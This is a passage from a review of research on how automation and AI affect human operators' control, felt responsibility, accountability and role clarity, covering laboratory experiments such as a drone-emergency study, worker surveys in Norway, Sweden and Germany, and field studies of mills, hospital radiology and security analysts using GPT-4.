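However, the line may be in different places for different tasks. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber compared several intermediate levels of automation in a dynamic control task. While the computer worked normally, people benefited most from having it carry out the actions, but this made them worse at recovering when it failed. When the computer selected the actions, people had lower workloads and a better grasp of the situation. Designers therefore can't assume that a person who makes the decisions will be ready to take over.

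### Checking code that an AI wrote

The engineer's control depends mainly on whether he finds the faults when he reads the agent's code, and on what makes him accept it.

*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) describes an experiment in which programmers answered questions that tested their expertise, then tried to solve a problem from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, without AI. They then received an AI-written solution, with or without explanatory comments, to help them refine their own. The researchers measured how closely each final answer resembled the AI's solution. Comments significantly affected how much of the AI's code people adopted, whatever their expertise.

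Comments describe what code is meant to do but don't affect how it runs, so programmers who respond to them are responding partly to presentation. This could be sensible, since a comment can make a fault easier to see, but a fluent comment could also reassure a reader about code that doesn't do what the comment describes. The similarity score can't distinguish these cases, because it is the same whether a person copies a good solution or a bad one. A more direct test would plant known faults in an agent's code, vary the comments and count the faults that reviewers find.

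There is broader evidence that people have trouble judging whether AI output is accurate. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which people and AI systems together did worse than the AI would have done alone. People who cannot tell the difference may override accurate output and follow inaccurate output.

AI help can also affect the knowledge a reviewer needs later. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT performed better but retained less than those who worked without AI. This resembles Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators. The students were still learning to program, so the result applies more directly to the engineer's new colleagues than to him.

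### Measuring the sense of agency

The experiments so far measure what people do. Psychologists also study the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an event through one's own action. This feeling is one part of perceived control. It is hard to measure with a questionnaire because people may not pay attention to it until they are asked.

Intentional binding offers an indirect measure of the sense of agency. In the usual experiment, a person presses a key and hears a tone a fraction of a second later. She then estimates the gap between the two events, or reports where a fast clock hand was when each happened. People tend to judge the gap as shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when something else moved their finger. A gap of 250 milliseconds might feel like 190. Many researchers take a shorter perceived gap as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

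Bruno Berberian and three colleagues used this measure in *Automation technology and sense of control* (2012). Participants supervised a simulated aircraft with different autopilot settings and estimated the time between their action and its result. Binding weakened as the autopilot did more, and participants also rated their own control lower.

Critics dispute that binding measures agency. Marc Buehner reported in 2012 that people also perceive a shorter gap between two events when a machine causes the second, so the belief that one event causes another may be enough to produce binding. In 2019, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to match what people saw with and without an intentional action, and found binding of the same size in both conditions.

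If these critics are right, the weaker binding in the aircraft task could mean that participants saw a weaker causal link between the button and the aircraft. The link was weaker, because the autopilot was doing more. The participants' ratings still suggest that they felt less in control, so the conclusion does not depend on binding alone. But a company has reason to doubt anyone who presents the time estimates as an objective measure of how much control its operators have.

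### The drone experiment

The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues measured felt autonomy, felt responsibility and performance in the same 274 people, recruited online. Each of the ten emergencies came near the end of a forty-second flight video. A sound signalled a problem, such as strong wind or a failed camera, and the display highlighted the relevant readings. Ten seconds later six actions appeared, such as flying higher or landing immediately, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose.

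A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it did not recommend. One group of participants could choose from all six actions, and the others from four, two or one. In each of the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available. The group with one action was faster and more accurate than every other group, but the design gave it that advantage, because its participants only had to accept the action they were given.

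Cutting the choice from six actions to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy overall, which surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that the AI mainly removed actions that few people would have picked. The wrong actions it left were the ones that people in a previous study had chosen most often. At the first emergency, people choosing between two actions were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. People choosing among six were about 15 percentage points less accurate, but the difference had nearly disappeared by the ninth flight.

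#### Autonomy and meaning

Participants rated their autonomy and the meaningfulness of the task after the first, fifth, ninth and tenth flights. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 7 and come from the statistical model in the 2024 paper.

| | Flight 1 | Flight 5 | Flight 9 | Flight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, one action | 4.31 | 4.10 | 4.17 | 3.85 |
| Autonomy, two actions | 4.62 | 5.09 | 4.81 | 4.36 |
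| Autonomy, six actions | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 4.79 |
| Meaningfulness, one action | 4.96 | 4.86 | 4.72 | 4.53 |
| Meaningfulness, six actions | 5.27 | 5.36 | 5.43 | 5.38 |

Faas and colleagues conclude that the effects of having no choice grew stronger over time. The gap in meaningfulness between having one available action and having six widened at every measurement, from 0.31 to 0.85 points, but most of the change in autonomy came between the first and fifth flights. After that, the autonomy gap between one action and six stayed roughly level, and the gap between one and two narrowed. Ten flights are too few to tell whether people would get used to having no choice or resent it more.

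Among participants who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made more accurate decisions, by about 5 percentage points for each extra point of felt autonomy. However, participants filled in the questionnaire after learning whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel more autonomous. The result therefore does not show that autonomy improved their decisions.

#### Responsibility for a crash that nobody could prevent

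After the unavoidable crash in the tenth flight, participants with a single action felt less responsible than the other groups, and less as though they had caused the crash or could have foreseen it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between participants with two, four and six actions.

Faas and colleagues see an opportunity for designers to remove poor options from an interface without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn that designers might offer pseudo-options to produce the same feeling, and they argue that participants felt responsible only when their choice was meaningful.

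The last flight supports the warning more than it supports the argument. All six actions failed in that flight, so people with several actions had no more power to save the drone than people with one, yet they felt more responsible. Nine earlier flights had taught them that one action would work, and the feedback explained only why the drone had crashed. Their sense of responsibility therefore depended on how much choice they appeared to have. If the plant's optimiser offered the operator three settings that would all overheat the column, she might blame herself for picking the wrong one.

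The evidence on how participants judged the AI is less clear. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that judgements of the AI's and the developer's responsibility did not change between conditions. But their results include a significant effect on the AI's responsibility, with a difference between the one-action and six-action groups, and no significant effect on the developer's. This discrepancy does not affect the much larger drop in felt responsibility, but it means the paper cannot support a claim that people without a choice judged the AI the same way.

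Participants could also reject every action, but rarely did. Participants given only one action rejected it most often, in 22 of about 700 decisions. During the first nine flights, rejecting it meant turning down the only action that would have saved the drone. The figures for the four groups add up to 50 rejections, although the paper's discussion section gives 44.

Faas and colleagues acknowledge that the participants' lack of training as overseers may have affected how responsible they felt. A professional might feel responsible even with only one button, because she had accepted the job of pressing it. She might also object to the interface before anything crashed, but the experiment gave participants no way to do that.

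### Owning the work and answering for it

Programmers show a more gradual change. In *Whose Code Is It?*, Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) had each developer work with coding assistants at three levels of autonomy. The AI offered minimal help at the low level, made substantial suggestions at the medium level, and wrote complete code at the high level.

The developers' sense that the code was theirs weakened with each higher level. Their identification with it held up at the medium level but dropped substantially at the high level. They felt less responsible at the medium and high levels than at the low one, though they still felt some responsibility. They also became less comfortable claiming ownership in front of technical reviewers. But they were equally willing at every level to accept accountability for production systems, the live software that customers use.

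These results only partly match those of the drone experiment. The drone's overseers felt just as responsible until they had no choice left that seemed real, whereas the developers already felt less responsible at the medium level, when they still had plenty of choices. This may be because the overseers made nothing and could judge themselves only by their decision, while a developer also knows how much of the work she did. Each developer also compared all three levels in turn, which may have made the differences more noticeable.

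The developers in this study of thirty people said they were willing to answer for code that no longer felt like theirs. This would be reassuring if it held after a failure, but nobody was asking them to explain one. Camargo, who discusses the study, asks whether anyone would attribute code in the same way after a failure as after a successful delivery, and notes that answering this would require evidence of what people do after something goes wrong.

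The students who used ChatGPT also felt less ownership of their code. On average, they regarded 44.6% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 80.8% for students who could use Google but not AI. Eleven of the 29 students in the AI group would have named ChatGPT as a co-author or the main author, according to *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*. None of the 26 students in the other group would have named Google as either, although three would have listed it as a secondary author.

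*Delegated Minds* (Rose, Coors and Weinmann, 2026) found that using generative AI reduced people's perceived control, their knowledge of the work, the effort they felt they had put into it and their sense that it reflected them. These losses lowered their feeling of ownership, which statistically accounted for the whole drop in felt responsibility. If lower ownership caused that drop, a company could protect felt responsibility by having the engineer design the billing change himself before the agent writes it. But this kind of statistical analysis cannot establish which feeling comes first, and people who already feel responsible for a piece of work may come to regard it as theirs.

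#### An assistant that speaks before anyone asks

Colleagues may see a supervisor's role differently from how the supervisor sees it. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, showed fifty people four videos of a team meeting. A loudspeaker in a decorated pot, called TAI, represented the team leader's AI assistant. TAI gave either good or poor advice on topics such as holiday planning, and it either waited to be addressed or spoke unprompted.

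Half the participants had leadership jobs and answered as the team leader. The others had jobs where they reported to a supervisor, and answered as team members. Both groups rated the leader's sense of accountability from 1 to 7.

| TAI's behaviour | Leader's view | Team members' view |
|---|---|---|
| Poor advice, only when asked | 5.41 | 5.92 |
| Poor advice, unprompted | 5.45 | 6.00 |
| Good advice, only when asked | 5.72 | 5.37 |
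| Good advice, unprompted | 4.53 | 4.16 |

When TAI spoke up unprompted, the ratings fell only if its advice was good. Good advice lowered the team members' ratings by an average of 1.2 points and the leaders' by 0.3. Ratings of the leader's autonomy followed a similar pattern and were by far the lowest when the assistant was both competent and proactive.

This suggests that a better tool may weaken a supervisor's standing most when it also acts without being asked. A coding agent that finds and fixes billing errors overnight might leave the engineer feeling less accountable than an equally capable agent that waits for his instructions. The evidence is thin because participants imagined themselves in someone else's meeting and nothing in the videos went wrong. If the holiday calendar failed, a team might still blame its leader even if it thought he felt less accountable.

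### Whether accountability makes people check

If people check less when a tool does more, a manager might tell them that they will have to justify their decisions. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this idea in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Participants worked on a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong directions. The researchers made some participants accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer omission and commission errors than participants who were not accountable.

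Other participants, who were held accountable for narrower matters such as how quickly they responded, did not get the same benefit. This makes sense, because a person who must justify her speed has no reason to pause and consult a second instrument. The insurance company could make the same mistake by holding the engineer accountable for how many of the agent's changes he approves each day.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated scenarios where they could make both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But those who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other information, and made fewer errors.

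Pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, so an experimenter's request may add little to the accountability they feel. Students don't answer to either, which could explain why the same measure worked on them. The difference among the pilots is harder to interpret because the researchers found it after the experiment rather than creating it. Being careful may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check more, in which case persuading careless pilots to feel accountable might not make them check more.

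### Comparing felt responsibility with measured responsibility

Douer and Meyer also tested their measure of causal responsibility against how responsible people feel. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* describes two experiments in which people classified items with help from systems of differing quality. For each combination of person and system, Douer and Meyer used their model to calculate the responsibility score an ideal decision-maker would have. They compared this score with participants' actual scores and with how responsible participants felt.

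All three were strongly related, so people generally sensed when a system was doing most of the work. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system to help them. They relied on it less than they should have, so they contributed more than was ideal and felt correspondingly responsible.

These participants' feelings were accurate in one sense, because their interventions did affect the results. But the interventions, like the die-roller's reversals, often made the results worse. Felt responsibility alone is therefore a poor target for a company that wants better decisions.

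In a later experiment, reported in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2020), Douer and Meyer paired people so that one made decisions with an automated aid while the other watched. The two generally agreed on how capable the decision-maker and the system were and how responsible the decision-maker was. When outcomes were bad, however, decision-makers tended to attribute them to the system, while observers gave too little weight to the system's capabilities when judging the decision-maker's responsibility.

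This is a small laboratory version of the moral crumple zone. The observers sat next to the person they judged, watched the same events and had no reputation to protect, but they still underestimated the machine's part. An investigator who sees only a log with the operator's name in it has less information than they did.

### When nothing real is at stake

The participants in the drone experiment received £6.32 for about forty minutes, and their mistakes could not injure anyone. With such low stakes, people may check less if they don't take the task seriously, as Sheridan and Hennessy warned. They may also check more because they know they are being tested and expect something to go wrong. The share of failures that people miss in a simulation is therefore a weak guide to the share that operators miss in a plant. Comparisons between groups are more reliable, provided that the stakes would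 affect both groups in the same way.

Laboratory experiments cannot easily make failures as rare as they are at work. At the Israeli dairy's rate of about one false alert in 4,000, a participant would need to handle about 40,000 alerts to encounter ten false ones, which would take about 111 hours at ten seconds per alert. Experimenters therefore usually make failures more common, but people who have just seen the automation fail have a good reason to watch it. Short sessions also cannot reproduce the gradual loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

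Responsibility may be the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. Participants in these experiments usually answered to a researcher, who could not fire them, sue them or give their names to a newspaper. They could agree with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" without consequences, while the billing engineer could lose his job over a similar admission.

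## Surveys of workers during restructuring and automation

Surveys reach people whose jobs have actually changed, after a department closed or a new system arrived. But the main surveys cover general staff and welfare workers, so their results apply to plant operators only by analogy.

### What employees report after a reorganisation

Fløvik, Knardahl and Christensen (2019), in *The Effect of Organizational Changes on the Psychosocial Work Environment*, followed employees of 66 Norwegian organisations. Between 2004 and 2013, a total of 12,652 people filled in a first questionnaire, and 8,965 completed a second two years later. Respondents reported whether their company had gone through a reorganisation, downsizing, layoffs, a partial closure or partial outsourcing in the past twelve months. They also rated their working conditions on a five-point scale, from "very seldom or never" to "very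 often or always".

The paper reports a single score for role clarity that covers both a job's goals and its responsibilities, so readers cannot tell unclear goals from unclear responsibilities.

The table compares employees who reported a reorganisation in the first questionnaire with those who did not.

| | First questionnaire | Two years later | Two years later, adjusted for first score |
|---|---|---|---|
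| Role conflict | +0.24 | +0.22 | +0.10 |
| Role clarity | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Job control | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.03 (not significant) |

These differences are small. A rise of 0.24 would result if about one employee in four moved up a full point and the others stayed the same. The fall in role clarity would result if about one in eleven moved down a point.

The last column does not establish Fløvik and colleagues' suggestion that role clarity recovers as people get used to their new duties. The first questionnaire came after the reorganisation, so its scores already reflected any early loss of clarity, and adjusting for them removes much of that loss from the comparison. Without the adjustment, the gaps after two years were nearly as wide as at the start. The adjusted figures make a narrower comparison, between reorganised employees and people who had given similar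 answers two years earlier, and on that comparison the reorganised employees did worse for role conflict.

Employees who reported one kind of change had more role conflict than those who reported none (+0.16), but not significantly less role clarity or job control. Those who reported two or more in the same year had more role conflict (+0.27), less role clarity (-0.11) and less job control (-0.09). The plant's operators might be in the second group if the company installed the optimiser while also merging control rooms and outsourcing maintenance.

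The organisations volunteered for the study, some because they wanted help with a staff survey, and 78% of the respondents worked in the public sector. Managers who volunteer may handle change better than most, so the study may understate the harm. Dropout could also distort the results, although employees who had reported a change were not significantly more likely to drop out before the second questionnaire.

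### Social workers with automated decision support

Unlike the Norwegian study, which concerned changes in companies, *How is automation related to work characteristics and employee well-being?* (Tafvelin, Forsgren and Stenling, 2026) compared people with and without a particular tool, automated decision support. The researchers invited all 17,793 social workers employed by Swedish municipalities, and about 39% replied. The comparison uses the 1,428 respondents who worked in financial aid, of whom 345 had the tool.

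Such a system typically analyses an applicant's income, household and past benefits, and produces a recommendation or a preliminary assessment. The social worker generally still makes the decision, much as the plant operator approves or rejects the optimiser's proposals. The category also includes software that does routine clerical work, so the results may not hold for more capable AI systems.

| | Without decision support | With decision support | Difference in standard deviations |
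|---|---|---|---|
| Role conflict | 2.91 | 3.02 | 0.18 |
| Contact with clients | 4.01 | 3.89 | 0.18 |
| Social support at work | 4.09 | 4.01 | 0.15 |
| Workload | 2.95 | 3.06 | 0.13 |
| Decision autonomy | 4.22 | 4.19 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Role clarity | 4.23 | 4.21 | 0.04 (not significant) |

The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. A difference of 0.18 standard deviations means the average social worker with decision support reported more role conflict than about 57% of those without it.

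The four significant differences are also statistically fragile. Tafvelin and colleagues had no hypotheses in advance and compared nine characteristics, including two measures of well-being, so one or two differences could have appeared by chance. The difference in workload barely reached the usual threshold for significance. None of the four would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment for making many comparisons.

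The paper's description of its sample also contains an unexplained error. It reports that the group of 345 people with decision support included 448 women, or 87.7% of the group. The percentages imply groups of about 511 and 923 people instead of 345 and 1,083. The paper may have divided the sample in two different ways, which would matter because the comparison depends on who belongs to which group.

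Burnout did not differ significantly between the groups, but this doesn't show that the extra role conflict was harmless. The correlation between role conflict and burnout (on a scale from −1 to 1) was 0.45 among people without decision support and 0.61 among those with it. If this correlation were entirely due to role conflict causing burnout, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations in role conflict would raise burnout by only about 0.1 standard deviations. A sample this size could easily be too small to detect that increase.

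The autonomy result has a different limitation, because the survey measured perceived autonomy and not actual control. One questionnaire statement was "My job allows me to make a lot of decisions on my own". A social worker who accepted every recommendation could agree with this because she signs each decision herself, but she would score 0 on Douer and Meyer's measure of causal responsibility. The survey therefore shows only that decision support was not associated with a noticeable loss of perceived autonomy.

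### Whether role conflict grows more than uncertainty about duties

Both surveys seem to show that change at work creates conflicting demands more than it leaves people unsure of their duties. Role theory allows for either, but the two problems need different solutions, because a better job description does not resolve conflicting demands.

The Norwegian study allows a stricter test because some employees reported no change in the first questionnaire and at least one change in the second, so their first scores date from before the change. The next table compares employees who reported changes at different times with those who reported none in either questionnaire. It covers all five kinds of change and adjusts for first scores.

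| When employees reported a change | Role conflict | Role clarity | Job control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First questionnaire only | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Second questionnaire only | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Both questionnaires | +0.18 | −0.09 | −0.10 |

Employees who reported a change only in the second questionnaire had lower role clarity and higher role conflict, and the two differences were about the same size. This contradicts the idea that role conflict rises more than role clarity falls.

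Without the adjustment, role conflict in this group was 0.20 higher instead of 0.10, which implies that these employees already faced more conflicting demands before the change. Perhaps their organisations were short of money or staff and restructured for that reason. Part of the 0.24 rise in role conflict after a reorganisation, shown in the first table, may therefore reflect which organisations reorganise rather than the reorganisation itself. The gap in role clarity was 0.11 with or without the adjustment.

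The results for repeated change fit the idea better. Employees who reported changes in both questionnaires scored 0.18 higher on role conflict, twice the size of the drop in role clarity. Before the adjustment, the difference was 0.39, the largest in the study. Fløvik and colleagues suggest that repeated change may wear down people's ability to cope.

Results varied with the kind of change. Two years after downsizing, and after adjustment for first scores, role clarity was 0.05 lower and role conflict 0.04 higher. After a partial closure, the differences were 0.07 and 0.05. Only the losses of role clarity were statistically significant, although the estimates for the two outcomes were similar in size. When Fløvik and colleagues analysed all five kinds of change together, the lasting losses of role clarity were no longer significant, but role conflict was still 0.09 higher after a reorganisation.

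The Swedish comparison supports the idea more clearly, but it covers only a single point in time. Its role-clarity scale included the statement "I know what my responsibilities are". A social worker could agree with this statement and still not know whether her manager wanted fast decisions or careful ones, so the scale may miss some of the confusion that automation causes.

Together, the two papers show that role conflict accompanies both restructuring and automation. Neither paper tested whether the effect on role conflict was larger than the effect on role clarity, and results for the Norwegian employees who had a score from before the change suggest that it may not have been. Role conflict could still be the more harmful problem, because in the Swedish survey it had a much stronger correlation with burnout than role clarity did (−0.21 without decision support and −0.22 with it).

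### When technology sets the pace or gives instructions

German employees, unlike the Swedish social workers, reported a loss of control. Niehaus and colleagues analysed a 2019 survey in which 6,153 people said how often technology gave them instructions, such as what to do next. People who received more instructions had less say over how they organised their work, how fast they worked, how they approached a task and how much they had to do. They also repeated the same steps more often.

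These relationships were weak. Each one-point increase on the five-point scale of how often workers received instructions from information and communication technology was associated with 0.13 points less influence over organising their work. Someone who always received such instructions would therefore score about half a point lower than someone who never did.

Instructions from machines showed a similar pattern for control, but they were also associated with more information overload, more physical exhaustion and a stronger feeling of being drained. Niehaus and colleagues reported no link with burnout for information and communication technology, but this doesn't extend to machines.

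The two surveys may differ because the Swedish systems mostly advised a person who made the decision, whereas the German question was about technology that told people what to do. In supervisory control, the person instructs the technology. The optimiser might start as an adviser but become more like the technology in the German survey if the plant manager came to expect the operator to approve every proposal.

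Other explanations are possible. Only 16% of the Germans contacted took part. People without qualifications also received more instructions from information and communication technology than graduates did, and they may have had less control over their work for reasons unrelated to the technology.

Older research also suggests that workers' autonomy varies with the role technology plays in their jobs. *The Effects of Technological Developments on Work* (Beer and Mulder, 2020) reviewed 21 studies published since 1990. In one study of 18,723 European workers, those who did more computer work had more autonomy over their methods and task order (a correlation of 0.21), while those whose pace of work was set by technology had less (−0.19). Among 4,682 American postal workers, the correlation between machine-paced letter sorting and autonomy was −0.46.

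Evidence from safety-critical work is scarce. Tafvelin and colleagues cite a study in which air traffic controllers experienced more autonomy after automation was introduced. The study is probably *Adaptable automation for a more human-centered work design?* (2024), by Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann. Adaptable automation lets people choose how much of the work is automated, and having that choice may have given the controllers more autonomy. The finding would then have little bearing on the plant's optimiser, which works the same way whatever the operator prefers.

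### Mixed findings on role ambiguity and responsibility

Beer and Mulder's review contains one study that directly measured role ambiguity, or a lack of role clarity. Among 661 American workers, those who thought their technology was changing faster reported more role ambiguity (a correlation of 0.25). Feeling anonymous when using the technology was almost unrelated to role ambiguity. The rate of change could matter for the engineer because each new version of a coding agent may change what he can safely leave unchecked.

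The review's closest evidence on responsibility comes from 216 manufacturing workers in Israel. Those who worked with more complex automated machines had less control over the timing and methods of their work (−0.23), but did not report significantly more or less responsibility for production (0.11). This fits the worry that automation can reduce workers' control without reducing their responsibility, though the measure does not show whom managers would blame for a failure.

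Two interview studies suggest that surveys disagree because automation affects some jobs differently from others. In British pharmacies, an automated dispensing system gave some staff the chance to take on new tasks but reduced the roles of those who supported the system directly, such as technicians. Another British study, with 45 participants, found a similar split after a health service introduced robots to distribute medicines. Ward staff had less repetitive work and more contact with patients, while dispensary technicians worked faster, did more repetitive work and used less skill.

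An average over all these employees might show no effect, even though the ward staff's jobs had improved and the technicians' had worsened. This supports Parker and Grote's argument that a tool's effects depend on how managers design the jobs around it. At the plant, a company-wide survey could combine the operators with the central group that sets the optimiser's objectives, and one group's gains could hide the other's losses.

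Most of the 21 studies in Beer and Mulder's review concern computers, digital communication and older forms of automation, and 13 are qualitative. Interviews help explain how a job changed but cannot show how many workplaces changed in the same way.

### How a clear AI strategy changes the picture

*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses repeated surveys of more than 30,000 American employees between 2023 and early 2026. Over that time, the share who used AI at work at least a few times a week rose from under 10% to over 27%. Employees also said whether their organisation had communicated a clear plan or strategy for bringing AI into its business practices.

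Makridis looked at whether such a strategy changed how frequent AI use was related to engagement and burnout. The engagement score combined four statements: that employees knew what was expected of them, could do what they did best, had someone who encouraged their development and felt their opinions counted. The table shows, in standard deviations, how frequent users differed from people who used AI once a year or less.

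| Outcome and comparison | No clear strategy | Clear strategy | Does strategy make a significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, different people | −0.01 | +0.20 | Yes |
| Engagement, same people over time | +0.01 | +0.08 | Yes |
| Burnout, different people | +0.12 | +0.04 | Only at the 10% level |
| Burnout, same people over time | +0.05 | 0.00 | No |
| Burnout, people who changed employer | +0.27 | +0.04 | No |

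The comparisons of the same people over time are more convincing because they rule out stable differences between employees, such as a general enthusiasm for new things. Most of the difference in engagement disappears in these comparisons, but a small but significant benefit remains. A strategy might therefore help frequent users feel more engaged.

The evidence on burnout is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Makridis writes that a clear strategy tends to reverse the link between frequent use and burnout. But in the comparison of different people, frequent users with a clear strategy still reported slightly more burnout than people who rarely or never used AI. He also emphasises the results for people who changed employer, among whom a clear strategy offset most of the extra burnout, but that sample was small and the estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect.

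Makridis predicted that AI use would reduce role clarity in organisations without a clear strategy and increase it in those with one. But answers to the survey statement "I know what is expected of me at work" were not significantly related to frequent AI use, whether or not the organisation had a clear strategy.

The result was clearer for a statement about having the materials and equipment to do the job right. Frequent users agreed with it less than non-users did, by 0.09 standard deviations, when there was no strategy, and slightly more when there was one. A lack of resources is one part of role conflict, so a strategy may help mainly when it comes with access to suitable tools. If the insurance company announced that every engineer should use coding agents but gave its reviewers no extra time, the announcement might do little for the reviewers.

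Employees also judged for themselves whether their organisation had a "clear strategy", and nobody checked their answers against a document. People who had recently received meaningful feedback were more likely to say their organisation had one, and Makridis suggests that employees infer a strategy from how managers communicate day to day. If so, part of the apparent benefit of a strategy could come from having a good manager. Makridis is affiliated with Gallup, the polling company that owns the engagement questionnaire.

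The survey counted any frequent use of AI, including asking a chatbot to draft an email, so it covers many people who do not supervise an automated process. Surveys of software engineers are closer to the billing engineer's situation.

### Separating the tool from the restructuring

None of these comparisons separates the effect of a tool from that of the restructuring around it. Fløvik and colleagues did not report which reorganisations involved new technology, and Tafvelin and colleagues did not account for recent restructuring. If Swedish municipalities reorganised their offices when they introduced decision support, the extra role conflict could come from the reorganisation.

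The Norwegian figures give a rough idea of how much of the Swedish gap restructuring could explain. Role conflict differed by about 0.1 points between the two groups of Swedish social workers. If restructuring raises role conflict by 0.24 points, as in the first Norwegian comparison, it would have to be about 40 percentage points more common in workplaces with decision support to explain the whole gap. If the effect is only 0.10 points, as in the stricter comparison, restructuring would have to have happened in every workplace with decision support and in none of the others. The two surveys used different questions, so this calculation can only suggest that restructuring probably explains some but not all of the gap.

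Other explanations are possible. A municipality might buy a decision-support tool because its staff already have too many cases, and the survey would then record high role conflict that the tool did not cause. Or well-funded municipalities might be the first to automate. Their staff would have had less role conflict to begin with, so the survey would understate the tool's harm.

Self-reports add another problem because the same person describes both the change and its effects. An employee who is unhappy at work may be more likely both to remember a reorganisation and to complain about conflicting demands. Company records of when each tool arrived and when staffing changed would remove that source of error.

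A better study would measure role conflict before and after a change in four groups of plants. The figures below are invented.

| What happened at the plant | Rise in role conflict |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.05 |
| Optimiser only | 0.10 |
| Restructuring only | 0.20 |
| Optimiser and restructuring | 0.45 |

Compared with plants where nothing changed, role conflict rose by an extra 0.05 points where only the optimiser was introduced, 0.15 where only restructuring took place, and 0.40 where both happened. The increase with both changes is 0.20 points larger than the two separate effects combined, which could happen if one operator now had to check proposals for three columns. A researcher who compared only the plants with both changes and the plants with neither would attribute the full 0.40 to the optimiser, although the optimiser alone accounts for an eighth of it.

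Companies rarely make such changes at random, so researchers would still need to check that the four groups were similar beforehand. As a practical alternative, a company could install the optimiser at its plants in a random order and keep staffing unchanged for the first six months. The plants still waiting for it would then provide a fair comparison.

Even a perfect study would have to decide whether to count staffing cuts as an effect of the tool. If the company can give one operator three columns only because it has the optimiser, the extra work is partly an effect of the optimiser. A designer improving the screen needs to know what the tool does when the job stays the same. Operators also need to know how their work will change once the company uses the tool as intended, including any staffing cuts.

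## Field studies of control rooms and operations centres

Researchers have to observe and interview people in their workplaces to find out who makes each decision and what happens when a worker disagrees with the machine. Two such studies from the 1980s still influence how researchers think about new technology at work.

### Mill operators who moved from the plant floor to screens

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes American pulp and paper mills that were moving operators from the plant floor into computerised control rooms. Experienced operators had judged the process partly by feeling the pulp, smelling the chemicals and listening to the machinery. In the control room they had numbers and symbols on a screen, and many said they had lost touch with what they were controlling.

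Zuboff called the old abilities action-centred skills. The new job required intellective skills, her term for building a picture of the process from data and reasoning about it. Until operators learned these skills, they had less actual control, much as Bainbridge would have expected. But the computers recorded the process in far more detail than anyone could observe from the floor, so operators who learned to use the data could understand parts of the process better than before.

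At one mill, a new computer system showed operators the cost of their energy and chemical choices as they made them, so controlling costs became a goal they could pursue themselves. Some managers were uneasy because controlling costs had been their job. Accountability changed too, because managers could use the computer's records to examine what had happened on a shift. Zuboff compared this to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time.

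Zuboff concluded that managers could either use the technology to replace the operators' judgement or share the data and let operators make more decisions. Her account cannot show how often managers chose each course. Much of the sense of loss also came from people who had once worked by hand. An operator who joined the mill after the change would have had no experience of manual work to compare with using the screen.

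### Two hospitals with the same scanner

Stephen Barley's *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986) provides a more direct comparison. Barley observed the radiology departments of two Massachusetts hospitals as each began using the same model of CT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. He watched how the radiologists, who are doctors, and the technologists, who ran the scanner, decided what to do during each examination.

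Barley compared two hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban, as they began using CT scanners. At Suburban, technologists came to make many routine decisions themselves. Radiologists at Urban gave more orders and sometimes took over the controls, and the technologists there learned to wait for instructions. Authority moved towards the technologists at both hospitals over time, but much further at Suburban. He attributed the difference partly to how much each group knew about CT scanning when the scanner arrived.

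The scanner therefore did not determine who controlled the work. Two plants could install the same optimiser and divide authority differently, especially if the operators understood it first at one plant and a central engineering group did at the other. But Barley studied only two departments, so other differences between the hospitals may have contributed.

Barley's evidence is mostly about control. Everyone wanted a usable scan, and he did not measure whether technologists became clearer about priorities when aims conflicted. Diagnosis remained the radiologist's job at both hospitals, so technologists with more discretion were still not answerable for it.

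### What security analysts asked GPT-4

Security operations centres are the control rooms of computer networks. Their analysts watch a stream of alerts about possible attacks, most of them false alarms, and decide which need action.

In May 2023 the security company eSentire began offering its analysts OpenAI's language model GPT-4. eSentire later shared anonymised records of their questions with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked over ten months.

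About 31% of the questions were about computer commands, typically what a command did. Another 22% asked the model to write or improve text. Only about 4% asked for an explicit recommendation, meaning a verdict such as whether something was malicious. About 3% of the 950 questions about commands asked for a verdict, and these came from seven analysts.

Analysts in the trial may have asked GPT-4 for few verdicts because they knew it lacked the facts to reach one. It had no access to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data. The 4% figure is therefore not enough to show that such tools "enhance analyst autonomy", though CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a press release about the trial, presents it as a sign that they do.

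When analysts asked what a command did, the model often also pointed out suspicious behaviour and suggested what to do next. Singh and colleagues did not systematically classify these answers, so the number of requests for a verdict cannot show how often the model influenced an analyst's verdict. An analyst who asked only for an explanation could still have adopted the judgement that came with it.

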